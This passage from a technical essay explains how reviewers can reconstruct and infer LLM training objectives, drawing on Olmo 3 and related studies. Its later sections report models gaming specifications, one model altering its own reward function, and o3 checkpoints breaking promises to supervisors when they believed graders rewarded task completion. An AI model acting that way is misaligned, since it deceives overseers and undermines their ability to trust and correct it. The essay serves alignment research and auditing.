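$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-(-1)}{0.01}\right) = e^{200}$$

which is a number with 87 digits. An even split is also the case with the smallest gap. With a success rate of $p$, the gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so at 90% it is 3.3 and the factor is about $e^{333}$.

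The calculation is idealised, because the advantages change as the policy improves and the penalty in this code has the gradient of the reverse divergence. But Vojnovic and Yun's formula accounts for both and leads to the same practical conclusion. For groups of 16 and a starting success rate of 50%, it gives an equilibrium success rate of about 99.9%, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model before it solved nearly every problem it could solve at all. The small learning rate and the number of steps are more likely to limit the change, so the reviewer has to measure the strength of this tilt instead of calculating it from the coefficient.

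In Olmo 3's RL stage, Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so the strength of the tilt again depends on when training stops. They also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the scale of each reward matters. When half the answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. When a judge gives half the responses to a chat prompt 0.8 and the other half 0.7, the advantages are 0.05 and −0.05. Chat made up about 20% of the Think model's RL prompts, but its share of the updates could be much smaller.

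Their code also discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Unlike Ramesh and colleagues' method, it doesn't restore each task's share afterward. The average update is therefore larger but keeps the same balance between tasks, apart from the effects of averaging over tokens.

### Objectives outside the losses

A developer can push a model towards a goal without putting that goal in any loss. Olmo 3 has several examples, all of which belong in the reconstruction.

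Other models wrote most of the responses that Olmo 3 is trained to imitate. In the Think SFT data, QwQ-32B wrote solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and DeepSeek R1 wrote responses to chat and safety prompts. Olmo 3 partly inherits whatever DeepSeek's developers rewarded in such responses. An entry such as "next-token loss on safety examples" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model that wrote the responses.

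The preference stage depends on two other models. For each prompt in the Think data, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. No person or judge compares them. Write $q_{+}$ and $q_{-}$ for the two models' distributions. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data contains the pair with $a$ preferred in proportion to $q_{+}(a)\,q_{-}(b)$, and with $b$ preferred in proportion to $q_{+}(b)\,q_{-}(a)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward that fits these proportions is $\log(q_{+}/q_{-})$, so the optimum of ordinary DPO is

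$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{q_{+}}{q_{-}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The DPO stage rewards whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one. Ettinger and colleagues intended it to reward better reasoning, and the results support them. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. But the formula equally rewards any habit that the larger model shows more often, even if it is unrelated to quality.

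Suppose the larger model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time and the smaller one 80%. Refusal then gets a lower reward than compliance, even if the developer chose the prompt to teach safety. This is one possible explanation for the rise in unsafe answers after DPO in Latif and colleagues' tests.

A judge model's preferences also become part of the objective. Qwen3 32B scores responses to chat prompts from 0 to 1 when no program can check them, sometimes without a reference answer. A reviewer should treat the judge's instructions as part of the reward function and test the judge on responses that matter for safety. If it gives a careful refusal 0.3 and a harmful but well-written answer 0.8, the RL stage rewards compliance on such prompts.

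Filters change the objective by giving some data a weight of zero. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the Think SFT data to remove responses that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. For RL on the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed prompts that it already solved more than 62.5% of the time. This saves computing power, but if a developer applied the same rule to safety prompts, a request that the model correctly refused nine times in ten would be removed, and RL would not correct the remaining failures. The 32-billion-parameter model reused the filtered list, so its selection of prompts depends partly on how often the smaller model solved them.

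Another filter controlled length in the Instruct preference data. Larger models write longer responses, and DPO would have rewarded length along with quality. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, without adding a length term to the loss. The resulting model did worse on some mathematics benchmarks, but they preferred it because its answers were more concise and usable.

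When a developer accepts worse results on one goal for the sake of another, that decision is good evidence of its priorities. In an early test of the Instruct SFT mixture, adding safety data lowered the average score on capability benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0 and the score on a coding benchmark from 23.2 to 14.0. Ettinger and colleagues still included safety data in the final mixture. That decision is better evidence of how much they valued safety than the data's 5.1% share of the mixture.

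Benchmarks also enter the objective through choices of data and checkpoints. To choose the pretraining mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures, then predicted which mixture would give the best average result on a set of benchmark tasks. These trials used only 3 billion tokens, too few to show the effect of repeating a source, so Ettinger and colleagues capped repetition at roughly four to seven times. For example, FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, appears about 4.5 times in the final run.

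During post-training, the developers compared checkpoints by benchmark scores and by informal "vibe tests", in which people tried out the model. The final Instruct model came from RL runs on two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe tests.

A reviewer should ask which benchmarks counted towards choosing the final checkpoint and how many candidates the developer compared. The details of Olmo 3's chat evaluation suite do not list a safety benchmark, but the results include a safety score, so it is unclear whether safety counted towards the average. The number of candidates matters because choosing the highest score tends to favor checkpoints that scored well by chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, repeated evaluations of one model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation,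 the best score among four equally good checkpoints would be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Finally, some checkpoints are made by averaging the weights of others. Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of the two midtraining runs for the larger model, and used a weighted average of two SFT checkpoints for Think. If log-probabilities changed in proportion to the weights, averaging two tilts of the same policy would give a tilt with the average of their scaled rewards. Real networks only approximate this. The two midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, while the averaged model scored 69.7. The reviewer can record the averaging as a separate step, but can't derive its effect from the losses.

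### How far each stage moved the policy

With the checkpoints from before and after a stage, a reviewer can estimate the KL divergence between them directly. The reviewer samples responses $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$ from the later model and averages the difference in log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

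Some prompts should come from the stage's own data and some from elsewhere, such as harmful requests when the stage trained only on mathematics.

For a right-or-wrong reward, this number can be compared with the smallest divergence that makes every response correct. The model reaches that minimum by dropping the wrong responses and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. If the earlier model was correct with probability $p$, the minimum is $\log(1/p)$, or about 0.69 when $p$ is one half. A measured divergence of 20 would mean that the stage had changed much more than correctness, perhaps the length or style of the responses. The reward function doesn't specify those changes, so a reviewer who read only that function would miss them.

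Benchmark scores are a cruder measure, but developers are more likely to have them for every checkpoint. Midtraining accounted for under 2% of the tokens used to train Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model, yet it raised the mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Long-context extension then lowered the score to 54.4. In the larger model, the same stage lowered the mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4. A reviewer who left this stage off the list because it only extends the context could not explain these drops.

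The reward during training is a poor substitute for either measure. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL on a single domain reached a higher training reward than RL on the full mixture but did not score better on the corresponding benchmarks. They suspect that the single-domain runs partly learned to exploit the reward.

### Rerunning with one change

Only rerunning training can show what a stage contributed. Ettinger and colleagues reran training for the 7-billion-parameter Think model without DPO, RL or both. The last row of the table shows what the full sequence would score if the separate effects of DPO and RL added up.

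| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | BigBenchHard | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 83.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 83.2 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 86.8 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Sum of separate effects | 74.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 80.8 |

The effects of DPO and RL add up almost exactly on average, but not on individual benchmarks. DPO and RL each slightly lowered the score on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, but together they raised it by 2.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, each raised the score on its own, but adding RL after DPO lowered it. Both results differ from the sum of the separate effects by several times the noise in the evaluations, although a second training run might have given different results. The difference on GPQA could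 well be noise. A combined objective that adds the stages may therefore summarize overall performance fairly and still be wrong about a particular ability, including safety.

Reruns that test data choices can be much smaller. To test a dataset for midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues typically trained on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the resulting model with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In a half-size version of this test, synthetic reasoning data raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7.

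Large changes in such scores need checking. In another test, the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0 when the instruction data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model had started to include the markers in its answers, and their main effect was to stop the scoring program from reading those answers.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment is a more precise example of how to do a rerun. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into midtraining. The inserted text replaced about 0.2% of the data, and the run otherwise used the same data in the same order as Ai2's own. For new documents that appeared once, the inserted document gained 0.022 more log-probability per token than its partner. The difference was 70% of that after SFT and 89% at the checkpoint corresponding to the released model. Testing only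 after SFT would therefore have overestimated how much of the difference post-training removes.

The partners were essential because a before-and-after comparison alone would credit each document with an effect that belongs to its source. Scientific papers that were not in the data also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This is more than the extra 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. A data source thus affects similar text as well as the documents it contains.

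A second random seed is just as useful, since it shows how much two runs differ by chance. Two of Ai2's runs differed by 0.0001 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075, on documents absent from both runs' training data. An effect of 0.022 is clear in an average over thousands of documents but would not be convincing for a single document.

### The combined statement

For OLMo 2 1B, the preceding steps lead to an approximate formula for the final policy:

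$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) + \frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{5} + \lambda_1(x)\, v_1(x,y) + \lambda_2(x)\, v_2(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Here $r$ is the reward implied by the preference data, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the verifiers' scores, 1 or 0, in the two RLVR stages. The strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are measured from the change in success rate during each stage. If the success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 75%, the odds triple and $\lambda$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Calculating $\lambda$ from the KL coefficient would give 200 or more.

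Describing the objective in words makes room for details that the formula can't include. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the description might read as follows. Training starts from a base model whose last stages favoured mathematics, code and reasoning. The model then learns to imitate filtered responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and to favour whatever distinguishes Qwen3 32B's responses from Qwen3 0.6B's. Training then rewards correct answers, working code, following instructions exactly and approval from a Qwen3 32B judge, until the computing budget runs out. At each stage, the developers keep the checkpoint that does best on their benchmarks and in informal tests.

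This statement has large gaps, which the reviewer should note beside it. It omits each stage's effects on prompts outside that stage's data, treats the teachers' preferences as known when they are mostly undocumented, and leaves out the interactions that appeared in the reruns. Each gap suggests a test, such as comparing the model's responses to harmful requests before and after the mathematics stages, or examining the teachers' own responses to the safety prompts.

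### When only a system card is available

Outside reviewers of a closed model usually have to work from its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They can use the eight items from the second step as a checklist, marking each as stated with numbers, stated in general terms or missing. The missing items show which conclusions the card can't support. Without the reference model, for example, a reviewer can't tell whether a later stage preserved an earlier tilt. If the developer reports using RL for safety but omits the reward sources, the reviewer doesn't know what the training rewarded.

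A list of training stages is not enough to reconstruct the objective. Both versions of Olmo 3 Think 32B were pretrained on web text, code and scientific papers, then trained with SFT, preference optimization and RL with verifiable rewards. The same model card could describe both accurately, even if it named every dataset and gave every loss formula. Yet their safety scores differ by almost 15 points, because one had three times as many RL steps.

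A reviewer who can ask the developer only a few questions should therefore start with the details that a general description is most likely to omit: when and why each stage stopped, which models wrote or judged the training responses, and which tests the developer used to choose between checkpoints. The developer can answer all of these without releasing the data or the weights.

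## Inferring the objective from the model, and the limits of doing so

A reviewer who lacks training records, or wants to check them, has to infer the objective from the model itself. How much they can infer depends on whether they also have the base model, intermediate checkpoints, the reward signal or some of the training data.

### Comparing the final model with the base model

If every stage tilts the previous checkpoint and reaches its optimum, the scaled rewards add up, and the log-ratio of the final policy to the base policy is

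$$\log \frac{\pi_K(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta_k} - \log Z(x)$$

A reviewer computes the left side by running the same prompt and response through both models and subtracting one log-probability from the other. The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the reviewer can compare two responses to one prompt but not responses to different prompts. *LaSeR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers used this log-ratio to study how alignment training shifts a model's behaviour.

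In the medicine example, the preference and safety stages changed the probabilities of the blunt answer, the careful answer and the refusal from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.29, 0.60 and 0.11. The log-ratios are about −0.90, 1.10 and 0.10. Subtracting the first from all three gives 0, 2 and 1, which are the total scaled rewards.

The method needs the probabilities that both models assign to text the reviewer chooses. The reviewer can compute these from open weights, but many commercial services return only text, and developers of closed models rarely release the base model.

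A larger problem is that the formula gives an answer even when its premises are false. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) points out that almost any model can be written as a tilt of almost any other. The paper does this for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which different companies trained separately. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the "reward" that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love". No training stage used that reward. The log-ratio only describes how two models differ, so a reviewer needs other evidence that training rewarded the difference.

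SFT causes the same difficulty. If the medicine model goes through the preference stage, then SFT, then the safety stage, the same calculation gives 0, 1.25 and 5.0. The preference stage's reward of 2 for the careful answer no longer appears, and no stage gave a reward of 1.25. The 1.25 arises because the demonstrations contain blunt and careful answers equally often, whereas the base model favoured the blunt one by 3.5 to 1.

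Rare words can also swamp the results. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ before and $q$ after:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

With the weighting, the common token scores 0.44 and the rare one almost nothing. In a test on a version of Gemma trained to favour ten words about authority, the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives tried. But the weighted scores no longer add up across stages, so they are better for finding what changed than for measuring the rewards.

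A reviewer should also request a record of which model the developer built the reward model on. In the same study, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked words about love and relationships higher. Christian and colleagues saw this difference even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, so a reviewer who has the preference data but doesn't know the starting model can't fully predict the reward.

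### A short list of objectives in plain language

A log-ratio assigns a number to each response but doesn't explain what the high-scoring responses have in common. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a method called Obj-Disco that turns a reward into a weighted list of plain-language objectives. It needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints from the training run. The list starts empty and grows as follows:

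1. Fit a simple function, such as a linear regression, that predicts the reward from the objectives found so far.
2. Draw a random pool of prompts and keep those where the prediction is worst, averaged over the checkpoints.
3. Show another language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, together with the current list, and ask it to describe the main trend.
4. Have a judge model score responses on each proposed objective, and select the objective that reduces the prediction error most.
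5. Check that several judge models give similar scores from the description alone, and that the average score follows a simple curve over training. Add the objective only if it passes both checks.
6. Repeat until the list reaches the length the reviewer wants.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the list contained clearer and more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

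The Obj-Disco paper reports that its method captures over 90% of reward behaviour in every setting tested, including those with popular open-source reward models. This percentage is the original reward earned by a new policy trained on the discovered objectives, divided by the amount the original trained policy earned.

That figure is easy to misread because the calculation doesn't subtract what the model earned before training. Suppose the untrained model earns a reward of 0.7 and the original trained policy earns 1.0. A policy that earns 0.9 then scores 90%, although it has reproduced only two thirds of the improvement. A policy can also earn most of the reward without the objectives with small weights, and a safety reviewer may care most about one of those.

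In 34 trials on the helpfulness reward model, Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time. Asking a language model for the whole list at once never found one, and using a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of trials. A single run of Obj-Disco therefore can't rule out a misaligned objective. If runs are independent, at least one of three would find one about 93% of the time.

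Chen and colleagues also asked people which of four models gave the response most like the original trained model's. People chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time and the untrained model 20.6% of the time. Random choice would give each model 25%, so the resemblance was above chance but modest.

The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. With only the first and last checkpoints, the method found serious misaligned behaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four when it used the whole series. Four trials are too few to measure the difference precisely.

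### A range of possible rewards

A reviewer without the reward signal can still try to infer it from the model's responses. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, collect one response from the model before training, $o^-$, and one from the model after training, $o^+$, for each prompt. They treat the later response as preferred and convert each response into a list of numbers, $\phi(o)$, taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights $\theta$, and the Bradley–Terry model gives

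$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Many values of $\theta$ fit the same responses, so the method keeps a probability distribution over them. It starts with a broad bell curve and updates it in five rounds of new pairs. The result is a range of rewards, some more plausible than others.

The Alignment Auditor uses pairs in which, as in Olmo 3's preference data, one model wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. The reward that fits these pairs is therefore the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The method in effect approximates this log-ratio from samples, so it can work when a service returns text without probabilities, but it still needs responses from the earlier model.

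Bou and colleagues tested the method on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, which they had trained to write less toxic continuations of about 20 tokens. Because they knew the true reward, they could compare the inferred one with it. When they trained a new model on the reward inferred after two or more rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The reward from the first round was too uncertain, and training on it produced repetitive, broken-off text that merely avoided toxic words. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper also covers a helpfulness task.

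The method flags prompts where the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the mathematics, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum and the distance measure both grow as the inputs move away from their average. The flag is good at catching unusual text but can miss a wrong reward on ordinary text.

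For a similar reason, a narrow range of rewards can be misleading. More pairs usually narrow the range even if no weighted sum of these features could represent the true reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is too restrictive for complex behaviour.

### Predicting what preference data teaches

Sometimes a reviewer has the preference data but not the checkpoints. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predict from the data which behaviours a model will learn. They treat the reward as a combination of concepts, such as refusal or heavy formatting. If $c_i(x,y)$ is a score for how strongly a response expresses concept $i$, and the concepts are independent, the tilted policy satisfies

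$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The method then groups features that tend to occur together and measures which groups are more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Those groups should become more common after training.

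They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, the preference data from Olmo 3. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). When the predictions were about a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%. Such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect was harder to detect.

Bhalla and colleagues found preference pairs that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after DPO. This is evidence that the preference data contributed to the rise in unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues measured after Olmo 3's DPO stage, although Bhalla and colleagues trained a Llama model. They also predicted, and then observed, that the model became more sycophantic about speculative physics, adopting the user's framing instead of correcting it.

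A match between prediction and result doesn't prove that a concept caused the change. To test that, a developer can subtract the concept's score from the reward and train again:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. If the behaviour disappears, the concept was probably responsible. Bhalla and colleagues added traits such as overconfidence to 5% of the training data, and the correction substantially reduced them.

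### Testing whether a stage used particular data

A developer may say that a stage included certain safety examples or left out certain benchmark questions. Membership inference can check such claims by looking for signs that a model has seen a text before, such as assigning it an unusually high probability. The standard measure of success is AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

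Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, compared 18 such tests on OLMo 2 models, using texts from outside the training data that closely matched those inside it. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two tests that reached it, Zlib, compares a text's probability with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it, so that repetitive text doesn't look familiar merely because it is easy to predict. Its AUC varied by stage and model size:

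| Stage of the data | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Midtraining | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Post-training | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the fact that midtraining data seems easiest to detect to the type of text it contains. The midtraining samples include GSM8K problems, and curated mathematics is much easier to detect than other data. AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42 when the texts from inside and outside the training data no longer matched. A reviewer who compares a developer's safety examples with unrelated text could therefore mistake a difference in style for evidence of training.

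Comparing the model with a similar one that was not trained on the text works better, but it rarely establishes whether a single document was in the training data. The OLMo 2 rerun by Banaei and colleagues is an ideal comparison because the two models differ almost only in the inserted documents. The AUC was 0.767, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other documents, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. At that threshold, about 79% of flagged documents would be true positives if half the documents under suspicion were in the training data, but under 4% would be if only one in a hundred were.

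Collections are much easier to test. With that ideal comparison, Banaei and colleagues needed just 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. An outside reviewer could instead use the released checkpoint from just before midtraining, which required 87 pairs. That comparison also links the evidence to midtraining, because the earlier checkpoint had not yet been through that stage.

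A model can also retain traces of the order of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) finds that later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones, so a text's probability correlates with its place in that order. Someone who knows the order can use this correlation to test whether another model derives from theirs. But the trace can be weak, as it was for the early and late documents in the OLMo 2 rerun, so a missing correlation wouldn't prove that a claimed order was false.

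### Why the final policy cannot reveal the separate stages

Even perfect knowledge of the final policy would not reveal what each stage contributed. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scaled rewards of two stages, and let $g(x,y)$ be any function at all. Add $g$ to the first reward and subtract it from the second:

$$\pi_0\, e^{(s_1+g)+(s_2-g)} = \pi_0\, e^{s_1+s_2}$$

After renormalising, the final policies are identical. Every response has the same probability in both cases, so no test of the final model's behaviour can distinguish them. The medicine example shows how different the possible histories can be. Each entry lists the blunt answer, the careful answer and the refusal in that order:

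| Preference rewards | Safety rewards | Policy after the preference stage | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.31, 0.65, 0.04 | 0.29, 0.60, 0.11 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.29, 0.60, 0.11 | 0.29, 0.60, 0.11 |
| 0, 5, 0 | 0, −3, 1 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.60, 0.11 |

In the second row, the safety stage does nothing, and in the third it penalises the careful answer. A reviewer who sees only the base and final models can't rule out either history.

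The reviewer also can't recover the stage weights, because dividing both a reward and its $\beta$ by ten leaves the scaled reward unchanged. If the base model is also missing, the reviewer can't separate pretraining from the rewards, because multiplying $\pi_0$ by $e^g$ and subtracting $g$ from a scaled reward leaves the final policy unchanged.

If a checkpoint was saved between the stages, the ratio of that checkpoint to the base model gives $s_1$, and the ratio of the final model to that checkpoint gives $s_2$, each up to a constant that depends on the prompt. But these ratios don't separate a reward from its $\beta$, or split a stage's reward into safety and helpfulness.

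Partial records can narrow the possibilities further. If they show that the second stage rewarded only correct answers, any difference in scaled reward between two equally correct responses must come from the first stage. The total reward for correctness remains ambiguous, since the first stage may also have favoured correct answers.

The proof is about behaviour, and two models that behave identically can still have different weights. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models trained in different ways to show the same unusual behaviour equally often. The training method and data strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect that behaviour. Weights may therefore contain information about a model's history, but this finding doesn't provide a way to reconstruct the stages. Because detectability varies with training, failing to find an objective inside a model is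 also weak evidence that the objective is absent.

### Why the combined objective is not the model's goal

Suppose a reviewer overcomes these problems and writes down the correct combined objective. It would describe what training rewarded, while a goal, in the sense that matters here, is what the model consistently pursues, including in situations that training did not cover. The argument that the objective doesn't determine the goal has three premises:

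1. Losses and rewards only steer changes to the weights.
2. Several learned strategies can do equally well on the same training data.
3. Those strategies can behave differently on new inputs.

In policy-gradient training, a reward is a number that scales a change to the weights. Nothing in the algorithm requires the resulting model to represent that number or pursue it as a goal. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this its central point, describing reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

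Turner went further and predicted that trained systems would not come to value reward for its own sake. One of Turner's arguments was that a system wouldn't yet know about reward early in RL, when its goals were forming. Turner withdrew this argument in a later post on the website TurnTrout, because pretraining teaches language models what reward is before RL begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it spontaneously.

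The same post distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from specification gaming, which is finding an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Specification gaming is far more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning. On average, RL increased specification gaming in all but one of the evaluations, even though the evaluations differed from the training environments.

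A simple training algorithm might produce a network that itself plans how to obtain reward. This possibility counts against Turner's prediction, but it doesn't contradict the premise, which is only that the algorithm doesn't guarantee any particular goal.

Two policies that agree on every training prompt get the same expected reward, however much they differ elsewhere, because the expected reward is an average over training prompts only. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution.

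Suppose training rewards the model for refusing to state a dangerous dose of a medicine. The model could learn to avoid harm, to refuse any question containing the word "dose", or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If every training prompt about a dangerous dose uses that word, and no harmless prompt does, all three strategies would receive full reward.

More varied data can separate the first two, but only if the cases that separate them affect the average reward enough. If two strategies differ on one prompt in a thousand and rewards range from 0 to 1, using the worse strategy lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. A run that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily produce a model that still uses the worse strategy.

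*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward in training can lead to goal misgeneralization. In theory, training that minimises the largest regret avoids this problem, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward earned. In simulated grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

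Strategies that earn the same reward in training can produce different answers on new inputs. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A. The reward was accurate on that data, but the model learned to choose by position.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a different object. The reward didn't determine what an agent should do when a maze contained two objects, but each agent's choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

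Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about what was new in the second, and swapping the stages could change its final preferences a lot. The sum of the two rewards is the same in either order, so it can't explain this difference.

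Brown and Young also found that these effects are partly predictable. They simulated how a few hidden variables would change during training and used them to predict the agents' choices, including for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit the simulation. The agents were simple, but the result suggests that a full training history could eventually help predict goals in ways the combined objective alone cannot.

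The most direct evidence from a large language model concerns the strategy of pleasing the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on different invented documents about what graders reward. One copy learned that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task.

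| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward completion | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that simply valued honesty should have behaved much the same in both cases. The individual rates are harder to interpret, because the documents may have made honesty more salient to the model, whichever belief they taught.

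Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked their method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

These results don't yet refute Turner's prediction. Turner's criteria require a model to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings, and also to interfere with the reward signal. The o3 checkpoints did show that beliefs about a grader can strongly influence what a model does, and that adding more training data has limits. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns full reward, so training doesn't select against that strategy as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

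A reviewer can investigate a model's goals by separating features that always occurred together in training. For the medicine question, the reviewer can describe a dangerous amount without the word "dose", then use the word in a harmless question. Testing whether the model is trying to please a grader is harder. A prompt can state that the grader prefers a direct answer, but Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such statements as a test and respond accordingly. For this reason, they changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning, so a reviewer needs permission to train a copy of the model to repeat their test.
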